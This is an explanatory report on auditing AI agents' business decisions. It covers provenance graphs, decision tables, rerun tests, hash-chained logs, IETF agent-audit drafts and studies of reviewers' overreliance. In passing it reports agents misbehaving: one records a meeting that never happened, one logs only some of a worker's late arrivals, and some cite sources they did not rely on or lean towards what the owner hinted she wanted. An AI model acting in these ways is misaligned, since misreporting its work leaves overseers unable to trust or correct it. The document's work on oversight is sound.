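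A humanoid robot still seems to have less authority than a human. Reporterzy.info's *Can a Robot Be Good Boss?* (2025), based on material from SWPS University in Poland, describes an experiment in which people did a deliberately dull task, changing computer file extensions. Either a human or the humanoid robot Pepper supervised them and told them to continue if they stopped for more than ten seconds. They averaged 23 seconds per file and completed 355 files under the human, compared with 82 seconds and 224 files under Pepper.

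These figures are hard to reconcile, because people who take more than three times as long per file should complete less than a third as many in the same time. A few very slow participants may have raised the average time, or the sessions may have differed in length. The experiment had no group supervised by a computer, so it does not show whether Pepper's body helped or hindered. Pepper gave orders without reasons, so the result is only about obedience.

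Neither experiment had a manager approve or reject a robot's recommendation, which is the situation that matters most for a management decision. In the power plant, the robot's advice was good, so following it was usually sensible. A company could test this situation by presenting the same recommendations and reasons to some managers through a robot and to others on a screen, including a few recommendations that contradict the data. If the managers who hear them from the robot approve more of the bad ones, the company should have its managers read the record before they meet the robot.

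## How can a decision be tied to its data and checks?

A manager reviewing an agent's proposal may find several hundred entries in its record. Perhaps ten bear on the conclusion, but an ordinary log does not mark them. Software can link the entries in a graph so that a reader can trace a conclusion back to its sources. A company can also use a written rule to make the choice, which settles in advance which facts count. If a language model made the choice, a tester can rerun the decision with some inputs removed to see whether the result changes.

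### Units and links in a provenance graph

A provenance graph has a point for each thing an agent read or produced and for each step it took. Lines connect related points, and each line is labelled with the relation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on tracking what agents do and developed a common vocabulary for these graphs.

The graph separates things from activities, as W3C does. An evidence unit, such as a sales table or a claim, has content that a reader can compare with other content. An execution unit, such as a search, has a start, an end and somebody or something that did it. An ordinary log often puts both in one entry, such as "fetched till data: $3,360". The graph records the fetch and the data as separate points, because a fetch can work perfectly and still return bad data.

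Wang and colleagues define nine types of link. The Monday case has an example of each:

| Link | Meaning | In the Monday case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received an item | The duplicate check received the till data | Read the log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The check produced a list of removed receipts | Read the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | New opening hours replaced the old ones on the website | Read the log, if the system keeps versions |
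| Derive | One item's content is a reworking of another's | The corrected sales come from the till data | Compare the contents |
| Support | One item is a good reason to accept another | The corrected figures support "Mondays lose money" | Judge the contents |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | The original and corrected totals for the same eight Mondays | Judge the contents |
| Invalidate | A later item with enough authority makes another unusable | The duplicates make the first result unusable | Judge the contents, dates and authority |
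| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The owner's question made the agent fetch the data | Read the log if software started the step automatically, otherwise rerun |
| Depend on | A step would have gone differently without something | The calculation would have given another margin with the original data | Rerun |

Time order is deliberately left off the list. The points have timestamps, but one step following another does not show that the two are related.

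The last column matters because links differ in reliability. Software can record "use" and "generate" automatically while the agent works. "Support" always requires a judgement by a person or a model, and judges may disagree unless they settle beforehand how strong a reason must be. The least reliable links are those the agent reports itself, such as its citations. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link with its origin. With these labels, an auditor can look for cited sources that do not support the claim, and for supporting sources that the agent never cited.

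### A view that shows only support

An auditor who only wants to know whether a conclusion is justified can use a narrower view of the same graph. This view keeps the support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation links and drops the other five types. It also adds "candidate" links, which mark a piece of content and a claim for inspection when the content could have reached the claim through the agent's steps but nobody has judged whether it supports the claim.

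In Wang and colleagues' worked example, an agent answers a question using a document, a note in its memory and a tool. The narrower view keeps seven of the 20 links they list, drops the other 13 and adds four new ones. One of the added links shows that the note, which new evidence later contradicted, may have influenced the final answer.

The narrower view is easier to read, but very different runs can look the same in it. Suppose one agent checks for duplicate receipts every month, and another does so only because the owner hinted that she would like Mondays off. Both find the same duplicates, and the corrected figures support closing on Mondays. The narrower view omits what prompted the check, so an auditor would need the full graph to see the hint and ask whether the agent had looked equally hard for errors whose correction would support staying open.

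The opposite mistake is to treat every influence as a justification. A false note in memory can cause an agent to act without being a good reason for the action. A full graph can record this correctly with a "trigger" link from the note to the action and no "support" link.

The vocabulary is careful, but its practical value is less certain. Wang and colleagues found their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they rated those works without a second, independent rater. None of the standard tests they reviewed covers the whole chain from source to action. They also report no experiment testing whether auditors reach better conclusions with such a graph than with an ordinary log.

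### The Monday decision, backwards and forwards

Written out in words, the main path through the Monday graph has six steps:

1. Fetching the data generated a copy of the till's sales for eight Mondays.
2. The duplicate check used that copy and generated a list of removed receipts and the corrected sales.
3. The calculation used the corrected sales and the 45% margin from the accounts, and generated the margin for an average Monday.
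4. The comparison used that margin, the wage list and the owner's rule, and generated the proposal to close.
5. The owner's approval used the proposal and the corrected figures, and generated her decision.
6. The change of hours used her decision and generated new entries on the website and in the staff rota.

An auditor who wants to know why the shop is closed can start with the new hours on the website and trace them back to the owner's decision, then to the proposal, and then to a comparison between margin and wages. The trail stops at the wage list and the rule because people supplied both. The auditor can trace the margin back to the corrected sales and then to the duplicate check, where she finds the test and the list of removed receipts, and she can skip everything else the agent did that morning.

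Suppose the check was wrong and removed some real sales. The auditor traces forward from the check and finds that it affected the corrected sales, the margin, the comparison, the proposal, the rejection of opening only in the mornings, the new hours, and the estimate of what closing would save. The owner did give her approval, but she had seen figures that may be wrong, so somebody has to ask her again.

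The original till data, the wages and the owner's rule do not depend on the check. The 45% margin also seems independent of it, unless the accountant took the sales figures from the same till. The trace may also lead beyond the Monday decision. If another agent used the list of duplicates to count a cashier's mistakes, the error reaches her personnel file, and an auditor can find this only if the two graphs share an entry for the list.

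A forward trace shows what somebody has to recheck, though some of it may turn out to be right. Here, the shop should still close unless more than about $267 of the $960 was real sales. The auditor can follow the graph to the list, but she then has to go through the receipts.

### Software that builds the graph

Drawing such a graph by hand for every decision would be impractical. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a program they built to run alongside an agent and produce a three-layer graph. They tried it on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

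The bottom layer preserves messages, tool requests, results and file references. Ordinary software extracts these by fixed rules and flags any entries it does not recognise. A second AI agent, the tracer, builds the rest. It groups closely related records, such as a command and its output, into evidence nodes and adds separate nodes for files, tables and charts. It then groups the evidence nodes into phases of work: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation and claims. It also adds links with six labels: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" and "supports". For a manager, "checked by" may be the most useful, because a figure without such a link has no recorded check.

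In the first of two examples, the agent had to clean hourly air-quality readings and describe the typical daily pattern of each main pollutant. Its first program failed because a required add-on was not installed. The graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful second run, and the checks of the report, tables and chart. The missing add-on affected only a table's formatting, so the failure gave no reason to doubt the readings. A reviewer could see this from the graph, but could not have learned from the final report alone that anything had failed. The table of missing readings also appeared next to the results. This was useful because an agent that misreads the code for a missing value can distort every average.

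In the second, more revealing example, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a programming library for graphs, that finds the shortest route through given points in a fixed order. The agent looked up how the library treats points that do not exist only after the function had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and tested again. The finished code contains one function and the agent's closing message reported one successful test run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour. "Figures checked" at the end of a business proposal can be as vague as that closing message, since the check may have covered the sales but not the wages.

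Kim and colleagues acknowledge that everything above the bottom layer is the tracer's interpretation and may be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so they keep the original records available. Their evaluation consists of the two examples. They did not test the program with outside reviewers, measure whether it saved time, or count wrong and missing links. A wrong link could do harm because a manager who sees "checked by" next to a sales figure may not open the record, which would show that the check concerned another table.

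*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this guesswork by recording the links while the agent works. It extends W3C's provenance model with entries for AI agents, their tools, the prompts they send to a language model and the responses. A programmer marks each tool in the agent's code. Whenever the agent uses a marked tool, the software saves the inputs and outputs and connects them to the model call behind them. The company therefore needs access to the agent's code, and unmarked tools can leave gaps in the record.

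The test imitated a system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for printing metal parts. For each layer of metal, a simulation scores several possible settings and an agent picks one. The agent also takes its previous choice into account, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. A shop has the same problem if its agent bases each week's prices on last week's.

Souza and colleagues give five example queries. A user can, for example, trace a choice back to the sensor readings, find the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or find the layers a faulty choice affected. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live connection to the printer's sensors was unfinished. The examples show that the graph links a faulty choice to its possible sources, but not how often users would identify the right source. One query is also meant to return the reasoning behind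 a choice, but it returns only the model's own account of that reasoning.

### A numbered record of managers' actions

In *Knowledge Acquisition on Team Management Aimed at Automation*, Flak describes a similar record designed for management. Every event and thing has a two-part number, one part for the item and one for its version. If a manager sets a goal, setting it is event 1.1 and the goal is thing 1.1. The goal may lead to event 2.1, in which the manager generates an idea, and to event 3.1, in which she describes a task. If the task turns out to be too big, she sets the goal again in event 1.2, and the new version of the goal is thing 1.2. Events and things correspond roughly to activities and entities in W3C's model.

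Ten tools on Flak's website, TransistorsHead.com, collect the data. Each handles one type of action, such as setting goals, choosing options, checking motivation or solving conflicts. Managers do their work in these tools, so it is recorded without extra paperwork or reliance on anyone's memory. In one experiment, a student in Helsinki set a goal called "Workshops for teenagers". The student first allowed a year for three innovations in social media, then revised the goal to one innovation in five months.

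This shows exactly what changed, but the published entry has no field for why the student changed it. Flak describes one numbered item as causing the next, but the tools record only what a manager entered and when, so an idea that came after a goal may have had another source.

*Impact of Artificial Management on the Work of a Team of Humans* (Flak, 2022) shows the limits of recording what people did without recording why. A website recorded three students as they planned a talent show for YouTube. Six months later, an "artificial manager" gave three other students the same task and issued commands based on the first team's actions. Only 17% of the second team's actions began within five seconds of a command, and two of its members said the orders got in their way. Of the 1,696 commands, 447 told them to check their motivation. The first team may have had good reasons to do this so often,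 but the program had only the sequence of their actions. Each team had only three people, so the result is plausible but anecdotal.

In a larger 2025 study, *Determinants of Replacing Human Managers with AI-Driven Virtual Managers. Results of Research*, Flak tried to predict a manager's next action. The data came from 60 students in 12 virtual teams and covered 2,668 actions. ChatGPT-5 used the first 1,499 to calculate which action usually followed which, and how long the change took. It then predicted the remaining 1,169, naming the right action in 26.99% of cases and getting the time wrong by an average of 716,855 seconds, or more than eight days.

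Flak concludes that AI can replace managers in structured work such as describing tasks, where the predictions matched best. But describing tasks was also the most common action, at 26.99% of those recorded. A program that always predicted "describing tasks" would get the same score without any information about management.

The identical figures suggest that the model did that, although Flak does not say so. A model that always picks the most common next action can get stuck. If people who describe one task mostly go on to describe another, the model will keep predicting "describing tasks". The other published shares fit this explanation because they match a total of about 1,167 actions, close to the 1,169 in the test and far from 2,668. Coincidence or a copying error is still possible, and the list of predictions would show which explanation is right.

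The description of the data raises further doubts. Flak attributes all 2,668 actions to one human manager, although 60 students took part, and describes the last 1,169 both as predictions and as recorded actions. Even perfect predictions of which tool a manager would open next would not have shown which data she used, what she checked or why she chose one option over another.

### Letting a rule make the choice

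A company can avoid much of the tracing by deciding beforehand how the facts lead to the choice. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design that uses a language model only to read documents. The model answers one question about a document, such as the price of a bag of coffee on an invoice, in a fixed format. Ordinary software checks what it can measure, for example whether the sentence the model quotes appears in the invoice. The system then applies written rules to accept or reject the answer as a fact, and records the reason if it rejects it. If somebody later withdraws the invoice, the system also withdraws everything that depended on it, which amounts to an automatic forward trace.

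Another set of rules can then make the decision. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the action for each. For the coffee price, four rows might be enough:

| Row | Is the invoice confirmed? | Margin at the current price | Rise needed for a 30% margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Any | Any | Keep the price and ask a person to check |
| 2 | Yes | 30% or more | None | Keep the price |
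| 3 | Yes | Below 30% | Up to 10% | Raise the price by that amount |
| 4 | Yes | Below 30% | More than 10% | Ask the owner |

Suppose a bag sells for $10 and now costs the shop $7.35, so the margin is 26.5%. Restoring a 30% margin requires a price of $7.35 ÷ 0.70 = $10.50, a rise of 5%, so row 3 applies. An outsider can repeat this calculation exactly, without a language model, and see what would have changed the result. At a cost of $6.90, the margin would be 31% and the price would stay at $10 under row 2. Competitors' prices are not in the table, so they cannot have affected this choice. If the owner dislikes the result, she can change a row.

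The remaining weak point is how the model reads the documents. If it takes $7.70 from the line for a larger bag, the quotation passes the check because it occurs in the invoice. The table then raises the price by 10%, to $11, without anyone's approval. An auditor can find this mistake quickly by comparing one number with one line of the invoice. Facts that require judgement are harder to check. If the model has to state whether an applicant has "relevant experience", a name can influence that answer as it did the interview decisions in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The table would apply the biased answer consistently, which would make the process look fairer than it was.

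Some companies may want to use the model's judgement without letting it make the final decision. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) puts legal rules first, company policies second and the model's score last, so a legal rule overrides the score. In its example, a payment firm asks for extra proof of identity if a large payment comes from a high-risk country and an unusual device. If the system raises too many false alarms, staff can change the score at which it reacts without changing the legal rules.

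*DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025) instead gives the language model a decision table in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard format. The model extracts the values, finds the matching row and returns the result. Under the prompt's instructions, it leaves out intermediate data, because these had caused confusion in later use. This approach loses much of the benefit of a decision table, since the model may apply the wrong row and its answer may not show which values it compared. Ordinary software can apply a four-row table reliably with almost no computation.

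Pricing suits a rule because it happens often, relies on a few measurable facts and has a goal that the owner can state beforehand. A mistake in the table will affect many prices, which makes it easier to find. Strategy suits a rule less well. A company considering a second shop may face that choice only once, with doubtful forecasts and several goals. *Hybrid AI Patterns* advises against its design if the decision itself is the unknown part. The owner could write a row such as "open if the forecast profit is above $40,000 and the rent below $3,000", but if she sets these limits with this one shop in mind, she is already making the decision when she chooses them, and the table would contain her conclusion but not her reasons.

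### Arguments for and against

An argument graph can record the reasons for a choice that no rule settles. Its points are arguments, and its lines show which arguments support or attack others. Suppose an agent proposes the second shop because the forecast shows a profit. The bookkeeper objects that last summer's street festival inflated the forecast. The agent answers that sales were just as high in spring, before the festival.

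Computer scientists have defined rules for which arguments survive such an exchange. Under a common rule, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it has fallen, and falls if any argument that attacks it stands. Nothing attacks the point about spring, so it stands. The bookkeeper's objection therefore falls, and the case for the second shop stands. If somebody then discovers that the till entered the spring receipts twice, the point about spring falls, the bookkeeper's objection stands again, and the case for the shop falls. A reader can see that the proposal depended on the spring sales.

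Some versions give each argument a score, which can separate weak reasons from strong ones, but somebody has to choose the scores. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* gives an example of such a record, a fault diagnosis in which a reviewer's two changes reversed the answer.

No scoring method removes a conflict between goals, such as when the owner wants growth but also wants to pay off her debts first. If these two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the rule accepts neither. Wang and colleagues likewise treat contradiction as a link that favors neither side. The record should then state that the owner chose to put her debts first. A summary that presents the result as the outcome of an analysis leaves out this choice, which was the only step that was entirely hers.

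*AI-Powered Decision-Making* (2026), by the German technology-transfer network Steinbeis, presents a simpler system. Several AI agents take the roles of chief executive, legal department, controlling, marketing and strategy. Each agent gives a recommendation with its reasons, the risks and opportunities, and its confidence, using the same format as the others. Software then weighs these answers and produces an overall recommendation, which may include conditions.

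The separate answers preserve disagreement, but the result can depend on how they are weighted. Steinbeis does not publish a formula, so this invented example averages scores from −1 (reject) to +1 (approve). Strategy gives the second shop 0.8, marketing 0.4 and controlling −0.9. With equal weights, the average is +0.1 and the system recommends opening. If controlling counts double, the average is −0.15 and the system recommends against opening. A reader of the record needs to know who set the weights and whether they did so before seeing the scores.

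The five roles may also be less independent than they appear, because they may share the same mistakes if they all run on one language model. The reasons they give have the same limits as any other written reasoning. In June 2026 Steinbeis described the prototype as complete and was looking for companies to test it. It planned to study acceptance, speed and the quality of the reasons but reported no results, so its claim that the system is transparent so far rests on its own description of the design.

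### Rerunning the decision without one item

A graph or a list of arguments does not prove that a language model relied on the sources it cited, and according to Wang and colleagues, a more detailed log would not either. A tester can check this with a variant of the cheaper-invoice test, by running the decision many times with and without one of the sources and comparing the results.

Here is an invented example for the coffee price, in a shop where the model makes the choice and no decision table applies. The agent explained the rise by citing the supplier's invoice. A tester restores everything it received and runs each version 100 times:

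| What the agent receives | Runs that raise the price |
|---|---|
| Everything | 92 of 100 |
| Everything except the invoice | 90 of 100 |
| Everything except an old note in its memory | 91 of 100 |
| Everything except the invoice and the note | 38 of 100 |
| Everything except competitors' prices | 55 of 100 |

Removing the invoice made almost no difference, although the agent had cited it. The tester can estimate how large a difference chance might produce. If the shares are p₁ and p₂ and each version runs n times, the margin of error for the difference is roughly

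2 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For 92% and 90%, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the 2-point gap doesn't show a real difference. The agent never mentioned competitors' prices, but they almost certainly mattered, because their gap is 37 points and the margin is about 11.

The supplier's cost still mattered to the decision. The old note contained the same cost as the invoice, so the agent could use either, and the number of price rises dropped sharply only when both were missing. The competitors' prices, by contrast, changed the decision but did not justify it if the owner had told the agent to set prices by margin alone.

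The number of runs needed to test combinations grows quickly. Ten items have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and with 100 runs each, testing every combination would take 102,400 runs. It takes fewer runs to remove whole groups first, such as everything about costs, and then divide only the groups that made a difference.

How the tester removes an item also affects the result. An agent that finds no invoice may fetch it again, so the tester has to prevent this. The agent may also become cautious because something is obviously missing. The tester can replace the invoice with last year's cheaper one, but that tests whether the amount mattered, which is a slightly different question.

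The same method can help identify which agent caused a failure. If a sub-agent reported that no cheaper supplier existed, the log proves that it sent the message, but not that the message affected the price. Wang and colleagues cite AgenTracer, a system that reruns tasks and inserts faults to find which agent and step caused a failure.

If a company will have to explain its agents' actions later, Wang and colleagues recommend spending money on the ability to rerun decisions and on people who judge whether the evidence supports them. They would log each step rather than every token, because logging every token would provide neither. A small shop is unlikely to run hundreds of tests each time it changes the price of coffee, and it doesn't need to if it uses a decision table. If a language model recommended dismissing an employee, a few hundred reruns would probably cost less than a day in court.

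## Can an outside auditor trust the record and use it?

The company that has to defend an agent's decision usually keeps the record of it, and ordinary files are easy to edit. An outside auditor therefore needs to know whether anybody changed the record later and whether anything is missing. Even a complete, unaltered record is useful only if somebody has the time and skill to find mistakes in it.

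### Chaining the entries

A hash, the short code that can reveal a change to a web page, can also protect a log. In a hash chain, software gives every entry a hash, or fingerprint, computed from the entry's content and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(content of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H stands for the hash function, a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat. To show how the chain works, a toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the dollar amount in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the calculation uses 0. In the Monday record, the first fingerprint is 360 and the second entry is for $960, so the calculation is 7 × 360 + 960 = 3,480 and the second fingerprint is 480.

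| Entry | Original amount | Fingerprint | Forged amount | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sales in the till data | $3,360 | 360 | $3,360 | 360 |
| 2. Duplicates removed | $960 | 480 | $660 | 180 |
| 3. Corrected sales | $2,400 | 760 | $2,700 | 960 |

The forged columns show what a manager who opposed the Monday closure might do. He changes the total for the duplicates to $660, because at that figure the shop should have stayed open. An auditor who recalculates the entry's fingerprint then gets 180 instead of the recorded 480. If the manager replaces the fingerprint too, the third entry no longer fits, because its fingerprint was calculated from 480. He can hide the change only by recalculating every later entry.

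The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so he could also look for a figure that restores the old fingerprint. Writing $2,500 in the third entry would bring it back to 760. Real systems commonly use SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

### Signatures and an outside copy

The forged chain is internally consistent, so an auditor who sees only that version will find nothing wrong. A digital signature makes the forgery harder. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A manager without the secret key cannot sign his new entries. But the company that runs the agent usually controls the key, so it can rewrite the chain and sign it again.

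The company therefore has to give a fingerprint to someone it does not control. If it sent the number 760 to an outside accountant on the day of the decision, a chain that now ends in 960 cannot be the original. One fingerprint protects all the entries before it, and the accountant learns nothing about the shop's sales.

Specialised services can do the same job. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a "transparency service" that works much like a notary. A company signs a statement and submits it. The service checks the statement against its rules, adds it to a log that it can extend but not rewrite, and returns a signed receipt. If the statement is confidential, the service may keep only a hash of it. The specification uses software supply chains as its example, but the method also works for other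 statements.

If the company lodges a fingerprint only on the last day of each month, it can still rewrite everything from the current month. It could also lodge several versions of a record and later present the most convenient one. An auditor should therefore ask the service for everything the company lodged about a case, as well as checking the receipt the company shows her.

All this proves only that an entry has not changed since the company lodged its fingerprint, not that the entry was true. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a company can register a false statement or withhold some statements and register the rest. The till data with the duplicates would have passed every check. So would Claudius's note about a meeting that never took place, if software had chained it as soon as the agent wrote it.

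### Looking for missing entries

Luna logged six of a worker's 17 late arrivals at Andon Market. Those six entries could still have formed an unbroken chain, because a chain shows if somebody removed an entry from the middle but not if an event was never recorded. To find the other 11, an auditor needs a record Luna did not write, such as data from the door lock, the alarm or the till's first sale of the day.

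What an auditor can learn from comparing an agent's log with a bank statement depends on which one she starts with. Suppose the log lists 41 purchases in March. If she looks up each of them on the statement, she learns whether those 41 payments took place. To find purchases missing from the log, she has to start with the statement and look for each payment in the log. If the statement shows 43 payments, she has two to ask about. They may have innocent explanations, such as a bank fee or a February order that the bank processed late.

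In the Monday case, an auditor could also have found the duplicates by checking a bank statement. If all the customers had paid by card, the bank would have received $2,400 before fees, although the till showed $3,360. Cash sales would make the comparison less exact, but the auditor could then compare the till with the cash deposits or with the stock that left the shelves.

Suppliers' emails can reveal options that an agent left out. If the agent reported that no cheaper coffee was available, but a supplier's sent mail includes an offer at $8 a kilo, the auditor can ask what happened to it. She should get the email from the supplier, because the company could have edited or deleted its own copy. In a hiring decision, she can compare the agent's list of applicants with the job site's.

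Comparing two records is a useful check only if they come from different sources. If the agent copies its purchase list from the bank's data every night, the two will agree even when the bank has made a mistake. An auditor also can't detect some omissions using records from outside the company. If an agent briefly considers opening only in the mornings and drops the idea, it sends no email and spends no money, so only its own software could have recorded the idea.

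### Two proposals for recording agents

In 2026, engineers submitted proposals for agent records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for an agent's log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how several organisations could keep matching records of work that passes between their agents.

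| | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 12 required fields in each entry, including the time, agent, action, outcome and previous fingerprint | Four types of record: conversations, actions, delegation and changes in permission |
| Who writes the records | The agent, or preferably a separate program where more trust is needed | The user's software, the agent and each outside service, with an independent auditing service |
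| Protection | A hash chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps | Optional evidence of which software was running, and an optional outside log |
| Reasons and options | Optionally, a hash of the reasoning and the number of alternatives | Reasoning if the model reveals it; no record type for rejected options |
| Current version | 19 August 2026, expires 19 February 2027 | 7 September 2026, expires 11 March 2027 |

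Sharif's example is an agent that pays £500. The log has six entries: the start of the session, a request to check the recipient against sanctions lists, the result, the decision to pay, the payment and the end. The decision entry records the agent's confidence as 0.97, the payment policy and the fact that the agent considered two alternatives, but an auditor cannot tell from it what they were. The format also forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores only their hashes. A company therefore needs a second, linked store for the invoices and calculations, and the auditor can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them.

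The August version adds a requirement that each entry state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. If software logs a refusal only afterwards, the log does not prove that the refusal prevented anything. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires an entry before any payment or other outside change, and expects another afterwards with the result.

But this label is only a claim by whoever writes the log. In Sharif's example, the entry for the sanctions check is labelled as written before the action, but it also includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. This is probably a slip, but it shows why an auditor should look for an outside timestamp when the order of events matters.

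Sharif also recommends that a separate program write the log, because an agent that records itself could leave things out. In the example, a gateway between the agent and its tools writes the log, but the names of the agent and the gateway both belong to the same imaginary company, Acme. This protects the log from the agent but not from Acme. A further suggestion partly solves this by having the company keep a searchable copy of the log and somebody else keep a copy that nobody can edit, with software comparing the two every hour or every day.

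The time and storage these protections require are a weak reason to leave them out. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing add about two milliseconds to each entry, and that 10,000 entries a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes. Claims about legal compliance need more caution. The August draft still gives August 2026 as the start date for the EU AI Act's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them for employment systems. It also treats the agent's name, version and model as the "reference database" in the Act, but that requirement concerns systems such as face recognition.

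Kühlewind and Birkholz start from a different problem. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. If each party keeps its own record under a shared case number, an auditor can compare the records and find where "cheap" dropped out of the request. The airline's record should describe the request as it arrived, even if the booking agency's agent claims to have sent something else. This builds comparison with outside records into the system.

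The design works best for questions of authority, because its records show who passed a task to whom and which permissions applied at each moment. It does not require a check of the data behind a decision. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that it cannot handle a service that will not record events, or operators who all conspire to falsify their records.

Neither document is a standard. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*, anyone can write such a draft, and it has no formal status. Sharif's draft is marked "Intended status: Standards Track", but this is the author's aim, and the official entry for the March version shows no adoption by an IETF working group. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz is also an individual one, and its intended status is only informational.

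In 2026, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Dingle, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a meeting as a step towards a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, and the published history gives no reason. By contrast, the transparency service described by Birkholz and colleagues has a published specification that passed IETF review and gained consensus. A company can therefore lodge fingerprints by an agreed method today, but it has to decide for itself what its decision records contain.

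### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Auditors and managers may approve a bad decision even with the record in front of them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

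The result suggests showing reviewers the invoice next to the agent's proposal, and the agent's argument afterwards. A reviewer who first reads a fluent account of rising costs may not open the invoice. If she sees that the invoice is for a larger bag, she can reject the proposal without reading the argument.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 731 people in total, that used a fictional maze to vary how hard it was to check an AI's advice. People blindly accepted the advice less often when explanations made checking it much easier than solving the maze alone. This fits with the other experiment, since a source can be easier to check than an argument. A decision record should therefore highlight the few figures that would change the result, such as the $267 of real sales that would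 have kept the shop open on Mondays.

There is less evidence on records of an agent's steps. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and people could take part in either stage. Their involvement could help during execution, but they easily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong. A manager who has to approve a tidy list of steps may also trust it too easily.

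A recommendation can strongly influence the person reviewing it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose applicants from different racial groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. An employer therefore cannot assume that a manager's approval will remove the kind of bias that changed Tamika Williams's result when her name was replaced with Todd Baker.

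Experience in business does not solve the problem either. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some Boston Consulting Group consultants a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interviews with staff to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. About 84% of those who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who could use it. A newer model might have solved this case, but consultants would still have to notice when it got other cases wrong.

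None of these experiments gave reviewers a full decision record with data, checks and rejected options. A company can test its own reviewers by mixing deliberately wrong proposals, such as a price based on last year's invoice, in with the real ones. If reviewers approve half of the planted proposals, they probably miss many real mistakes too. The software must block the planted proposals from taking effect, and the company should tell reviewers that it sometimes runs these tests.

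### Forty decisions a day

Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions a day and a careful review of each takes six minutes. Reviewing them all takes four hours a day, or 80 hours for the 800 decisions made in a month of 20 working days. A manager who has only 40 minutes a day can spend one minute on each decision, a sixth of the time a careful review takes.

The manager could reduce the work to eight hours by reviewing a random sample of 80 of the month's 800 decisions. But if eight of the 800 are wrong, the chance that all eight fall outside the sample is about 0.9⁸, or 43%. If she recognises only half of the mistakes she sees, the chance of finding none rises to about 0.95⁸, or 66%. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that there were no mistakes. Sampling is better for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes, and it doesn't help an employee whose case was not selected.

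Reviewing by level of risk gives the most time to decisions that could do the most harm. One day's work might look like this:

| Type of decision | Number | Review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline, dismissal or hiring | 2 | All, 30 minutes each | 60 minutes |
| Large orders and price changes | 8 | All, 6 minutes each | 48 minutes |
| Routine orders and reminders | 30 | 3 at random, 6 minutes each | 18 minutes |
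| Total | 40 | 13 reviewed | 126 minutes |

This takes about half as long as reviewing every decision for six minutes, and gives a dismissal five times as much review time. The company should set the levels by fixed rules, based on factors such as the type of decision and the amount of money. Sharif's format has an optional risk score, but the score is the agent's own assessment, and an agent that misunderstands a case may also underestimate its risk. The rules also need to cover related decisions, or ten small orders from one supplier could miss the review that one large order would get.

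A second AI system could read all 800 decisions and pass the suspicious ones to the manager. Suppose 16 are wrong, and the second system catches 12 of them but also flags 39 good decisions. The manager has 51 decisions to read, which takes about five hours a month instead of 80. But four wrong decisions remain, and people may trust them more because an AI has checked them. The manager should also read a random sample of the decisions that the system did not flag.

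Real AI reviewers make both types of mistake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described a model trained to criticise computer code. People preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, but it also flagged faults that did not exist. People working with the model flagged fewer of these false faults than the model did alone, and found a similar number of real ones.

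Long agent records were harder for the models of 2025. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 agent records in which people had marked the errors. The best model they tested scored only 11% at locating the errors and naming their type. Current models are considerably stronger, so this figure is weak evidence of how they would score now. A company should run the same kind of test on its own records before it relies on an AI reviewer.

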